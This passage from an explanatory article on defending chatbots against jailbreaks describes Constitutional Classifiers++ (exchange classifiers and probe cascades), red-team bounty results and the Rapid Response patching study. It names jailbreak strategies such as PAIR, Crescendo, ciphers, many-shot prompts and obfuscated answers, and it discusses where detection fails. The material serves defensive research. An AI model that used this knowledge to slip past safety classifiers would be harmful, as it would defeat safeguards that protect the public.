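These disguises made the chatbot less capable. On GPQA's hardest questions, one disguise cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. This gap suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

The main remedy was to let one classifier read the answer together with the prompt, which Cunningham and colleagues call an exchange classifier. They ran the input classifier on the whole exchange without retraining it. Any improvement therefore came from showing the classifier more of the conversation, since its training data included no new attacks.

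It cost about 50% more to run than the old pair, so they added a cheap first stage that screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges on to the expensive classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that scores the activations that the guarded model produces anyway while writing its answer. The probe's training averages the scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that a single odd word can't raise an alarm, and then weights each position by

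$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{s}e^{\bar z_s}}$$

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score at token *t*. Suppose a harmful answer opens with a harmless paragraph that scores −4 and then reaches a passage that scores 3. The harmful passage gets about 1,100 times the weight of a token in the opening, so training doesn't push the probe to call the opening harmful. In a harmless answer, a false alarm gets a high weight and a correspondingly large penalty. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system averages the two scores. On stored jailbreaks, the probe's errors overlapped less with the second classifier's than another classifier's errors did, which helps explain why the combination worked well.

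Cunningham and colleagues paid attackers to test four designs, using eight forbidden questions for each. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
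|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The first row changes how to interpret the 2025 bounty. Four of the 13 attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions at half detail, and each took an average of 27 hours to find. In the bounty, nobody did this for ten questions in thousands of hours, but the bounty's prototype refused about 44% of traffic, while the version in the first row refused less than 0.1%.

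Nobody found a universal jailbreak against the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours, and the one high-risk attack took 30 hours to find. These counts are too small to rank the designs with confidence. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the older design's rate, which is better evidence that reading the whole exchange helps. The campaigns also differed in the Claude model behind the classifiers, the rewards and some of the questions.

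Nobody in the paid bounty program found a universal jailbreak that drew answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in a footnote that expert attackers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks against the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can overfit to a limited set of cases, and they recommend regular testing by human attackers.

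Anthropic's post *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final design adds about 1% to computation. Willison (2026) noted on his weblog in June that Anthropic still claimed nobody had found a universal jailbreak against Claude Mythos. After a jailbreak led the US government to order the suspension of access to two Anthropic models, Anthropic described that jailbreak as potentially narrow and non-universal. Whether a jailbreak is universal matters less when a few answers are enough to do harm than when an attacker needs help with a long technical project.

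### Patching instead of generalizing

If new versions of known attacks keep getting through, a developer might stop trying to cover them in advance and instead block each one soon after it appears. The defense then only has to generalize from the first few uses of an attack to the rest. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) tested how few examples that takes.

The researchers used six jailbreak strategies, including PAIR, Crescendo, ciphers and many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with examples of the chatbot misbehaving. They attacked GPT-4o and two small open models, each protected by Meta's Llama Guard 2, a classifier that checks prompts. The defender saw between one and 25 successful attacks per strategy. A language model then summarized the trick in an observed attack and wrote up to 1,000 imitations aimed at other forbidden requests, a step the researchers call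 proliferation.

Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using these imitations, and fine-tuning the classifier worked best. With one observed example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions of those strategies by a factor of more than 15. Across both kinds of test attack, the fine-tuned classifier let through about 12% of attacks without the imitations and about 1.3% with the full set.

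A method that needs less compute had a language model write text patterns that match the observed attacks. With only one example per strategy, the patterns cut the original strategies' success rate more than 15-fold. They lost much more of their advantage on the altered versions than the fine-tuned classifier did, because an attacker can escape a pattern by changing the wording.

The altered attacks that Peng and colleagues call "out-of-distribution" were less different from the known attacks than the term suggests, because the defender had already seen one attack from each family. The new cipher attacks used a different code, and the new many-shot jailbreaking attacks used more examples. The study did not hold back a whole strategy, so it doesn't show how a patch against five strategies would affect the sixth. The test attacks also came from fixed methods, and no one tried to get around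 the patched classifier. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who learn how the patching works may design attacks around it.

Limited generalization is less of a problem for rapid response, though, because the developer can patch each new family of attacks as it appears. The developer would have to keep patching for as long as the system is in use, as in Go, where each patch took little effort but another was always needed.

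### What patching takes for granted

A developer can patch only the attacks it notices. Peng and colleagues assume that it can recognize a jailbroken answer after sending it, even if the check is too slow or too expensive to run while the user waits. In their benchmark, the same language model detects harmful answers and determines which attacks count as successful. An attack that this model missed would count as a failure, so the benchmark can't measure how many successful attacks would go unnoticed. Obfuscated answers, which look harmless to a reader who hasn't seen the prompt, seem especially likely to be missed.

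Attackers on a closed service leave traces while they practice. Participants in the public challenge averaged about 900 chats each, and Anthropic suggests watching for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers. Bug bounties can also help, but mainly if people who report jailbreaks use similar strategies to people who don't. Someone who develops an attack elsewhere and uses it sparingly would be harder to spot.

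The defense also depends on how quickly the developer responds. In an invented example, an attacker needs 50 answers for a project and gets 20 a day with a new jailbreak. The developer has two and a half days to notice the attack, generate imitations, retrain the classifier, check that it doesn't block too many harmless users and release it. If the attacker gets 100 answers a day, the developer has half a day. Peng and colleagues therefore expect rapid response to work best when each failure does little harm and a dangerous project takes sustained use. They think rapid response alone may be inadequate where a single answer could directly cause substantial harm.
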